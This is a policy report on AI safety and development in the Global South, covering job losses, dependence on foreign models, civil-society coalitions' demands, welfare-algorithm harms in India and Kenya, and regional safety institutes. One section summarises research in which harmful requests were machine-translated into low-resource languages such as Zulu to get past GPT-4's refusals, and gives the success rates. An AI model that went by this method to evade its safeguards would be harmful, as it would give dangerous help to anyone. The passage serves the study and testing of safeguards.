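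Job losses are the most immediate risk. Automation is a greater threat to the Global South because many of its countries rely on labour-intensive industries, according to Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025). In February 2026, shares in Indian outsourcing companies plunged because investors feared AI assistants would replace customer-service and technical-support staff, Japan Today reported. Stuart Russell called such jobs ripe for replacement.

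Indian officials disagree. Krishnan told CSIS that Indians see AI as less of a threat because white-collar jobs make up a smaller share of employment than in the West. He has also cited a projection of 4 million new roles by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, according to The Federal's *AI will create more jobs than it replaces, says MeitY secretary*. His first argument is reasonable for India as a whole, but its outsourcing companies sell white-collar work. Neither a fall in share prices nor a projection measures jobs lost or created, since the first reflects what investors expect and the second what a government hopes for.

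The effect on public finances is easy to infer, although nobody has yet had much chance to measure it. When a company replaces a call centre in Manila with software from California, the Philippines loses wages, export earnings and the taxes on both. These losses would probably happen over years, so they would not count as a severe risk under Ireri and colleagues' definition. They are still a serious development problem, and AI safety tests would not prevent them.

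Dependence on foreign models is the only one of the four dangers that has clearly materialized. In June 2026, an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models. Like Africa, most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America depend on infrastructure elsewhere, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. There is therefore strong evidence that suppliers can cut off poorer countries, but weak evidence that this would be catastrophic, because the two models were so new that few institutions had come to rely on them. The danger would be much greater if, during a cyberattack, a government lost the model that defended its banks.

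### A ministry divides its budget

An example with invented figures shows how these differences should affect spending. A ministry has $10 million, and each $1 million it spends on vaccination reliably prevents $3 million of harm. It is considering moving $1 million to protection against a severe AI-enabled cyberattack, which has a 1% chance of happening in the next five years.

The expected loss is the probability of the attack times the damage it would do. The value of spending on protection is the expected loss times the share of it that the spending removes. Vulnerability increases the damage, and influence increases the share removed.

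| What the $1 million pays for | Damage if the attack happens | Expected loss | Share removed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences in a well-protected country | $500 million | $5 million | 20% | $1 million |
| Better defences in a vulnerable country | $2 billion | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| The vulnerable country lobbies a foreign developer alone | $2 billion | $20 million | 1% | $0.2 million |
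| Twenty vulnerable countries share the cost of lobbying | $2 billion each | $400 million in total | 1% | $4 million in total |

The well-protected country should keep its money in vaccination, which prevents three times as much harm. The vulnerable country should move the $1 million to its own defences. If it can only lobby a developer abroad, vaccination is again much better, even though the country is just as vulnerable. Lobbying becomes worthwhile when enough countries share the cost, breaking even at 15.

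The answer depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. For the vulnerable country's own defences, the break-even chance is 0.75%. If the true chance were 0.1%, the $1 million would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm. The ministry could still reasonably pay something extra to avoid a loss that would bankrupt the state, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. The example also covers only the first $1 million. Once the cheapest defences are in place, a second million would probably reduce the risk by less, so most of the budget should stay with vaccination.

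### Extinction, influence and low adoption

The example covers a disaster that some countries would survive better than others. Extinction would kill everyone, which weakens the argument that poorer countries have a special reason to worry about it. It also makes the phrase "rich-country concern" misleading, because most of the people killed would live in the Global South, which Arora says has 85% of the world's population.

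But countries with an equal stake in preventing an AI catastrophe do not have an equal reason to spend money on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and that $1 million from one government would reduce that chance by one part in a thousand. In a country of 50 million people, this would save an expected 50 lives. If vaccination saves one life for every $5,000, the same money would save 200. But across a world population of 8 billion, reducing the AI risk would save an expected 8,000 lives. A ministry that counts only its own citizens will choose vaccination, and if every ministry does the same, nobody pays for the protection that would save the most lives. If the $1 million reduced the risk by only one part in a million, vaccination would save more lives even when the ministry counts everyone.

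Much therefore depends on influence, which countries don't gain by being more exposed to AI's harms. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, describe a continent with more exposure to these harms but limited infrastructure and influence. Abungu and colleagues recommend forming coalitions, which assumes that those coalitions would be heard.

An earlier article, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), tries to support that assumption. It argues that some countries could matter by hosting the computers that train advanced models, supplying the workers whose feedback shapes a model's behaviour, regulating local developers who adapt open models, and helping write international rules.

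These levers differ in strength. Computing power is so concentrated in the United States and China that hosting gives influence to only a few other countries. Developers can move feedback work elsewhere or partly replace it with feedback from AI, so a country that used it as leverage might only lose the jobs. The third lever, which concerns a country's ability to cause harm, is stronger than it looks. Adan notes that tools for designing biological agents need relatively little computing power, so the resources to build dangerous ones may already be available in many countries. Such tools could be built in a country with no frontier developer, so the leading powers have their own reason to help pay for its regulator.

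Influence over international rules is the most realistic of the four for the G77. One of the article's precedents is the role developing countries played in shaping how the world weighs drug patents against public health. One question in the article is what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Krishnan's description of AI as the one chance to leapfrog is close to that view, and a government that held that view might resist rules intended to slow dangerous systems.

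Low adoption gives poorer countries some protection. In South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, less than 13% of people use the internet, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*. If a country's hospitals do not rely on a foreign model, they can keep running when the supplier withdraws it. Speakers on Thigo's panel advised governments to avoid single suppliers and keep non-digital alternatives. One of them, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance, wondered whether people without digital access might keep mental skills that others lose, though he called the idea "a bit out there".

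Low adoption protects people from only some dangers. Few people in South Sudan have outsourced office jobs to lose, but a disease would reach them without the internet. A cyberattack on a central bank or port could also harm people who have never used a computer. Low adoption is also unlikely to last. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on an online forum, argues that frontier AI is reaching Africa before its institutions are ready. Thigo himself said that young Africans already use these tools so widely that governments can hardly refuse them. Staying offline for safety would also mean losing the schooling and health advice that Arora describes, which is a serious loss.

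### How much of the objection survives

Putting urgent needs first is a sound rule for most of a national budget, but it does not justify spending nothing on AI risk. A vulnerable country may gain more from its first cheap cyber defences than from another million for an existing programme. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) recognises large benefits and risks for developing countries, and calls for safeguards alongside innovation.

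The premise about influence is the strongest of the four for a small country acting alone, but it is weaker for India, Brazil, or a bloc that votes together. It is also a stronger argument against expensive programmes than against diplomacy, since adding a sentence to a G77 statement requires almost no spending.

The claim that the risks are speculative is out of date for cyberattacks and sudden loss of access, but it remains fair for AI-assisted pandemics and loss of control, where the evidence consists mainly of tests, expert judgement and theory. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce its own kinds of misaligned AI and more likely to reveal failures that could happen anywhere. An African government therefore has little reason to fund a separate theory of loss of control, but tests in African conditions might reveal a fault that developers elsewhere had missed.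 It also matters who does the testing, since Costa Rica's science minister has pointed out that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms*.

Attention is scarce, but governments don't have to choose between present and future dangers. Inkstick's *Pitting existential risks against near-term AI risks is a false dichotomy* makes the general case for handling both. Some measures help with both kinds of danger. Disease surveillance is useful against cholera as well as an engineered virus, and a second software supplier also helps in an ordinary contract dispute. The overlap is smallest for loss of control, where the main work is testing models before release. Thigo was content to leave that work to a few scientists, which most governments could afford if others paid for the computing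 power.

Whether officials act on AI risk may depend on how it is described to them. Oladimeji, who works with Nigerian officials, wrote in a forum comment that talk of existential risk "lands poorly" because it sounds Western and abstract, while economic sovereignty gets an immediate response. Appealing to sovereignty would be a good way to start a conversation about dependence on foreign models or lost jobs. It would be less useful for loss of control, since a nationally owned system could also escape its operators.

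## Civil-society groups that define AI safety by present harms

Thigo was content to leave rogue AI to a few scientists while governments dealt with more immediate threats. Civil-society groups in the Global South, meaning campaigners, researchers and lawyers outside government and business, mostly share his priorities, but they do not want scientists alone to define "safety". They argue that a system is unsafe if its use or the way companies build it harms people, whatever laboratory tests show. Two coalitions took this argument to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The argument challenges the frontier-risk agenda's idea of safety, but it also embarrasses developing-country governments, which cause some of the harms.

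### The joint statement and the submissions

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published their *Joint statement* (2026) on 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The two groups wrote that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, which is close to the UN Panel's figure for the two countries.

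The full text, republished by CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, does not contain the word "safety". Each of the five demands still implies a test that an AI system could fail, and the last column of the table spells out these tests.

| Demand | What the coalitions want | What would make a system unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| End "AI extractivism" | The precautionary principle; a global minimum standard for dignified work | Its makers relied on degrading labour, or released it without first examining the harm it might do |
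| Common but differentiated responsibilities | International commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models | It ties a country to a supplier over which the country has no influence |
| Stop corporate impunity | A moratorium on remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons; a binding UN treaty on transnational companies | It violates human rights, or nobody can hold its maker responsible |
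| Fair data governance | "Development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders; communities' rights over their own data | Its developers used a community's data without giving it a say |
| Global public compute | A "CERN for AI", a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries | Only its owner has the machines to run or examine it |

The moratorium is closest to an ordinary safety rule, because it would have governments stop the sale of named products. The other demands fit only a much broader meaning of "safety."

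Both coalitions used the word "safety" in their answers to the UN's questionnaire. In its submission of 30 April, the Global South Alliance argued that trustworthy AI requires democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. The Global Digital Justice Forum said in its submission of 7 May that voluntary safety commitments had failed. It wanted an independent mechanism that could require risk assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system and audit companies and public bodies afterwards.

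Both coalitions also chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of their four priorities on the form. But the Alliance also asked the Dialogue to "move beyond a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" that it had seen at past summits, so its choice, at least, did not reflect support for the frontier-risk agenda.

These groups also answered the form differently from bodies that speak for states. On what would make the Dialogue a success, the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) named more coherent regulation, wider access and benefit-sharing. The Alliance put first agreed "red lines", uses of AI that governments should treat as unacceptable.

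### Why a tested model can still do harm

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, explains this reasoning in Tech Policy Press. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when a system interacts with particular institutions and people. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a new country, because the tests don't cover those interactions.

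The UN Panel, for example, reported that machine translation systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A test for dangerous capabilities would not detect that error, and an accuracy test would detect it only if the test covered the patient's language.

Institutions matter just as much. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly rejects 10,000 of a million claimants (the figures are invented). In a country where appeals correct nine in ten of these mistakes, 1,000 people lose their benefits, compared with 9,000 under the same software where appeals correct one in ten. Orembo argues that tools such as transparency reports work only where courts, regulators and journalists can act on what a company discloses.

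In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis of TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group in the Alliance, calls for independent audits before governments or companies use AI in areas such as credit, benefits and criminal justice, with continuous monitoring afterwards. She also wants companies to publish error rates by gender and skin tone, because an overall error rate can hide the fact that a system fails mostly on Black women.

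Frontier tests are still useful, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous everywhere, however good the local courts are. Orembo calls such concerns legitimate, and her argument shows only that passing the tests is not enough.

### Data workers in Nairobi

Labour conditions are part of the coalitions' case because some harm happens before a model exists. The best-documented example is Sama, a San Francisco company whose Nairobi hub provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023.

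The moderators described watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours with too little counselling, and want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental-health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard.

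Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the workers, so Kenyan courts could not hear the claims. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 but refused to make the companies keep paying the moderators in the meantime, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported. The labour court took up the case again on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

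Sama moved from moderating posts to building AI and went on labelling data for Meta. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* describes Kenyan workers who labelled footage to train technology for Meta's smart glasses. One told Swedish reporters of a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed his wife changing her clothes. The Swedish investigation appeared on 27 February 2026. In April Sama announced that Meta had ended the contract and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Some workers blamed the colleagues who had talked to the press, although Sama's management never linked the end of the contract to the investigation. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, gave Sama 3 points out of 10.

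The case of the glasses suggests a reason to treat this as a matter of AI safety, although critics could fairly say that it belongs to labour law and that the safety label adds nothing. Customers learned that strangers were watching them undress because data workers told reporters. No test of the finished product would have revealed this, and workers who expect to lose their jobs for speaking out will report fewer such faults.

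### Food cards in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika caused harm after it was deployed. Police first used it to identify criminals, and the state government then used it to check who deserved welfare, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The system combines records from many sources, such as car ownership records, and links them to individuals. It matched the late husband of a woman named Bee, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials accepted the match, and the family lost its right to subsidised food.

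Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and refused 142,086 new applications without notice. The government at first claimed that all those excluded were fraudulent claimants. Reporters found that faulty data had caused several thousand wrongful exclusions.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check Telangana's cancelled ration cards in the field, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. One judge asked why nobody had received notice or a chance to respond. In November 2023 the state's High Court ruled that two of the women who had sued were eligible for food, but they still had to wait for new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024)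 reported that two months later the state was using the same technology to issue new cards.

Many of the 1.86 million cancellations may have been justified. The several thousand known mistakes are well under 1% of the total, and the software might look accurate in a test even if the true number is several times higher. The damage came largely from officials, who acted on its results without warning people and left them to prove their poverty in court. The company that runs the system did not answer the reporters' questions. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from private firms makes them harder for outsiders to investigate, so both the firm and the state escape accountability.

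### Participation without power

The coalitions doubt that a seat in the talks would change much of this, and scholars have raised similar doubts. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) takes up the "paradox of participation" from earlier writing on development and inclusion, in which an institution can bring in people from poor countries while the harm to them continues, because the people who were already in charge still set the agenda, allocate the money and make the decisions.

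Png applied the idea to AI governance bodies that had begun to invite more members from the Global South. She wrote that their debates still neglected low-paid data labour, the mining of minerals for hardware, and companies' testing of risky products where the law is weak. As an example of such testing, she cited Cambridge Analytica, which used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before it did so in Western democracies. In its submission, the Alliance uses the term "ethics dumping" for a similar practice, the use of experimental AI in countries that have no rules for it.

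The argument also applies to the G77's demand for an equal say. In Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former UN official describes how senior staff from poor countries sat at the decision-making tables of the International Atomic Energy Agency although their own countries had little nuclear expertise. The official fears that the UN's AI Panel will repeat the pattern.

The coalitions are open to the same criticism because they also ask for a great deal of participation, and the Forum wants at least half of the Dialogue's time for speakers from outside government. If Png is right, more speaking time could also leave the distribution of power unchanged. The coalitions' demands for a binding treaty and a moratorium answer the paradox better, because those would limit what companies and states may do regardless of who attends the meetings.

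### Against their own governments

The coalitions share the G77's complaint about concentrated power, but they name American and Chinese companies. The G77 would find that hard to do because it negotiates alongside China.

The coalitions and the G77 disagree on remedies. The Forum wants binding standards of public accountability, and both coalitions base their case on human rights, a term the G77 left out. After Geneva, the two coalitions and three other civil-society coalitions asked states to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", in a read-out report published by the Global Network Initiative. They also asked governments to answer for their use of AI in the Universal Periodic Review, the UN process in which states examine each other's human rights records.

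Kenya shows why these groups want outside scrutiny. In 2024 its government began using machine learning to set people's health-insurance contributions. The tool predicts a household's income from dozens of questions about its living conditions and possessions, and the household pays a share of that predicted income, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) reports that the government knew beforehand that the tool would overcharge the poor and undercharge the better-off. David Khaoya, an economist who advised the health ministry, told iAfrica that the system could assess either poor households or rich ones correctly, and that the government chose the rich. The health authority maintains that the tool is fair and protects low-income households (Nyambura,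 *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, 2026).

Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The strongest argument for the wider definition is that if safety means only what that network tests, a government can be an exemplary member while its own software makes hospital care unaffordable for poor people.

Kenyan groups have often had to sue their own government. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged the government's digital identity system in court on grounds of privacy and discrimination. In July 2026 the High Court struck down two new provisions of a cybercrime law. CIPESA's *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights* recounts this ruling and earlier ones like it.

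Governments can also side with the companies. Kenya's Katiba Institute and two Ethiopians are suing Meta in Nairobi, alleging that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One plaintiff is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post against him. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side.

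Governments could use the coalitions' own language against them. The Forum wants decisions about innovation to rest on the "full sovereignty of all nations and peoples", and it recommends building on the BRICS leaders' statement from Rio. A health ministry, for example, could quote both against anyone who questions its software. The Forum refers to "peoples" as well as "nations", but governments speak for both in UN meetings.

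### Does the wider definition set any priorities?

Safety rules have to establish what officials should do first. If water use, wages, trade law, deepfakes and biological weapons are all safety problems, calling something a safety problem no longer helps officials set priorities. This objection applies most strongly to the Forum, which writes that AI governance "depends entirely on" global structural justice, including reform of trade, taxation and intellectual property. Taken literally, this would mean that a ban on spyware has to wait for those reforms.

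The precautionary principle is similarly broad. The Forum wants it as the baseline for all AI development, which could hold back the spyware but also the chatbots that Arora's Afghan students use. The Forum's request for mandatory assessments is narrower and more workable, since it covers only high-risk systems.

Another worry is that a focus on present harms will draw attention away from severe ones. The Alliance wrote that governance should rest on lived realities and not be shaped "primarily by hypothetical future risks". "Hypothetical" was already a poor description of AI-enabled cyberattacks when the Alliance sent its submission, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview that month over what it could do to software.

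The summits offer mixed evidence on whether attention to one kind of harm crowds out attention to the other. Paris kept human rights and dropped severe risks, as the objection would predict, but Bletchley had covered both and New Delhi covered neither. This suggests that concern about either kind of harm competed mainly with enthusiasm for deploying AI.

Auditing welfare systems and testing frontier models compete for staff within a single office, because an engineer doing one is not doing the other. Few developing countries would be testing frontier models anyway, so this trade-off most affects the rich countries whose institutes do. Orembo proposes adding African languages and settings to international safety tests while keeping what they already cover.

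### One problem of accountability

The best reply to both objections is the red-line list in the read-out report, because a list of prohibitions is a way of setting priorities. The five coalitions want bans or moratoria on:

- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- systems that enable lethal force, or targeting without meaningful human control;
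- systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The last item is part of the frontier-risk agenda, in almost the same words that ministers used in Seoul. The joint statement four weeks earlier did not mention it. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which co-wrote the read-out, has members from both rich and poor countries, so the addition may not have come from the South, but the Forum and the Alliance still put their names to it.

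The coalitions justify the whole list by arguing that human rights law already applies to companies and states that use AI, and that some uses cannot be lawful under it. On this view, a welfare algorithm and a model that helps design a pathogen raise the same questions of who must show that a system is acceptable before using it and who is responsible for it afterwards. The Forum also cites the International AI Safety Report, the frontier-risk agenda's main scientific review, to support its call for mandatory assessments.

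Many of these tools would address both present harms and severe risks. A law requiring independent assessment before deployment could cover a frontier developer as easily as a welfare office, and it would bind companies more firmly than the promises they made in Seoul. Sequera Buzarquis asks for harmonised safety thresholds and cross-border incident reporting, which specialists in severe risk also want. The coalitions accept that accountability after the event is not enough, which matters most for harms too large to compensate.

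Loss of control fits the scheme least well. The coalitions note that oversight becomes more urgent as AI systems act more independently, but their red lines do not include systems that evade their operators. Assessments before deployment could also come too late, because a model might cause harm inside the company during training.

Putting everything on one list also makes political agreement harder. Few governments would defend AI that helps build biological weapons, but several use facial recognition against their critics. Those governments might sign a ban on the first but refuse if it also covered the second. Two separate agreements would be easier to reach, though the coalitions could reasonably fear that governments would sign the weapons agreement, which requires them to give up nothing, and never return to the one on facial recognition.

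## Safety institutions built for and by developing countries

Few developing countries have people who can carry out the independent assessments that the civil-society coalitions want. According to Onmanorama (2026), the UN's Scientific Panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, but found that hardly anyone checks whether they work and that the institutions needed for independent testing barely exist. Since 2024, governments and researchers in the Global South have started to build such institutions, usually arguing that safety is part of development and should not wait for it.

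### How safety might serve development

Wiaterek and colleagues describe safety and security as conditions for lasting innovation. They reason that AI helps a poor country only if people use it, and that people use a system when they trust it to work without hurting them. Investors also prefer countries with clear and stable rules. Spending money to find and fix failures should therefore lead to wider use and more investment.

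Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because a clinic cannot rely on a tool that misunderstands its patients. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). When a pregnant woman there says in her own language that her waters have broken, a literal English translation is "I have thrown away water". A model relying on that translation would miss an emergency that should send her to a health facility.

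The evidence for the wider claim is thinner. Wiaterek and colleagues point to M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users and helped it spread. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a law on mobile money and issued full regulations only in 2014. The case is better evidence for careful supervision of a popular service than for strict rules in advance. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which makes it harder to argue that distrust is holding adoption back. They cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion, but these figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of the continent's output.

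The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that people will stop using systems that harm them. A farmer can delete an app that gives bad advice about pests, but a welfare claimant in Telangana or a patient in Kenya cannot opt out of software that officials chose. Both governments kept using their systems after the errors became public. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said in the same New Delhi session that there is "no penalty of not being safe". Safety is profitable where the people at risk are also the customers, but elsewhere a law or a court has to penalize unsafe systems.

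The argument also hardly applies to the most severe risks. Few people avoid a chatbot because it might help a stranger build a weapon, so testing for that danger will do little to raise adoption.

Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that building safety skills also gives governments bargaining power. A government without its own experts has to rely on a supplier's claims about what a model can do, and may end up leaving its lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies. A health ministry that can show how often a model misses emergencies described in Chichewa can demand a repair, a lower price or a way out of the contract. The ministry still needs an alternative supplier, because a company that expects no competition can ignore the test results.

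Bąk and colleagues add a reason for rich countries to help pay. They argue that if a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, the resulting gap in detection affects everyone. They also want the UN Dialogue to set up a standing group on catastrophic risks, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. They admit that policymakers in their own region, Asia, have barely begun to discuss such risks.

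### Weaker safeguards in other languages

The best technical support for both arguments comes from tests in which people make dangerous requests in languages that developers neglected. Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse such requests, and a model often learns to understand another language without learning to refuse dangerous requests in it.

In 2023 three computer scientists at Brown University, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, tested how GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, responded to harmful requests in languages other than English. They used Google Translate to translate 520 English requests, sent the translations to GPT-4, and translated its replies back into English. They then classified each reply as helping with the request, refusing it or unclear.

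| Language of the request | Share of harmful requests GPT-4 helped with |
|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| Hmong | 29% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% |
| Zulu | 53% |
| Any of the four languages other than English | 79% |

The last row describes an attacker who tries all four translations and needs only one to work. For four languages with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin and Italian, the same method succeeded with 11% of requests. The attacker does not need to speak Zulu, because free software translates in both directions. If a safeguard against helping with biological weapons fails in Zulu, it therefore fails for everyone, including people in rich countries.

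OpenAI has replaced that version of GPT-4 several times, so the figures don't measure current models. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes ran a broader test, led by Singapore. Eight countries, including Kenya, and the EU took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Another AI model judged the replies, and people who knew the languages checked its judgements.

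The testers found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. This result is less dramatic than the one from 2023, but the two are not directly comparable because the later exercise used different models and prompts. The reliability of the automated judge also varied. If a model gave 30 unsafe replies in Telugu and the judge, also weak in Telugu, detected only 15, the model would look twice as safe as it is, and only a Telugu speaker could correct the figure. The testers recommended translations adapted to each culture, more careful instructions for the judge and clearer guidelines for the people checking it.

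Developing countries have an advantage in this work because they have people who speak the languages being tested. The UN Panel has since advised governments to test models in local languages, including dialects, before using them in public services, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). But covering every language would be difficult. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a research community that builds African language data, is working on 50. The 2025 exercise used about 600 prompts per language, so repeating it for all of them would take about 1.2 million prompts, which testers would have to run again for each new model. A single language can also vary by region. Chenai Chair, who directs Masakhane's language hub, pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa do not speak the same Kiswahili.

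### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's summit. Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, leads it. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the other founders are the Center, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, expects many countries will not have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks independent groups that work close to where people use AI can supply some of the evidence in the meantime.

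The network announced five projects for its first year:

1. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for AI in many languages.
2. A classification of gender-related harms, as the basis for a database of incidents.
3. Guidelines for governments that buy AI.
4. Better evaluation methods, beginning with AI's effects on labour markets.
5. An assessment of whether generative AI tools give clinicians what they need.

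In its submission to the UN Dialogue, the network asked for independent evaluation instead of companies' self-reporting. It is also preparing a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The network presented an outline in Geneva on 8 July and plans to publish the first edition before the Swiss summit in June 2027.

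The project on government buying matters most for the network's influence. The network has no legal powers and can only publish its findings, but a ministry that adopts its guidelines can refuse to buy a product that fails to meet them. Without such buyers, companies would meet a benchmark only if they chose to.

Its finances are less clear. Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, promised "all necessary support" at the launch without mentioning a sum. The Global Center lists Luminate, Meta, Google, the Gates Foundation and the German aid agency GIZ among the partners in its research as a whole. If the network raised money from the same organisations, two of its funders, Meta and Google, would be companies whose models it wants to test.

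### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools that governments recognised in the New Delhi Declaration, came out of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes the plan as an open, "federated" repository, where contributors can keep their tools in different places and users can find them through one system. It is meant for countries that support the principles of responsible AI but lack the resources and technical help to apply them.

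In December 2025 the working group was still discussing an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). By February the name no longer included "Safety" or "Global South". In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Ravindran rejected the idea that the summit had neglected safety. He said opening a summit in the Global South with existential risk would have been the wrong approach when AI could improve health care and schooling for hundreds of millions of people.

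The OECD, Mozilla, Mistral, Britain's AI Security Institute and others invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026 to help shape the Commons. The chosen tools also go into the OECD's own catalogue. The project gains experienced partners, but the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, helps select tools for poorer ones.

A free tool saves a regulator from writing its own, but the regulator still needs people to run it, understand the results and act on them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, argued after the summit that "narrow technical tools" are not enough without legal and institutional reform. The Commons will be useful to a country with three AI specialists mainly if it comes with training.

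### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The governments of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, agreed to create a regional AI safety network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, proposed it. Two months earlier, ASEAN's secretary-general, Dr Kao, had called it the world's first regionally endorsed network of its kind. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, Kao (2025) also said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is closer to the language of loss of control than anything in the G77's statements.

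The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help develop national and regional safeguards. In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia confirmed that it would host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The plan reported by the US-ASEAN Business Council also included a governing council of senior officials. The leaders had left ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model", according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network does not seem to have announced a budget, staff or test results since.

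ASEAN's regional network could start faster than most because one of its members already tests models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024, checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Malaysia announced its own institute in 2026 to carry out safety assessments and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Malaysian government is also preparing an AI governance bill, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. Any power to act on test results is more likely to come from such national laws than from the network, since ASEAN works by consensus and rarely binds its members.

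### India's AI Safety Institute

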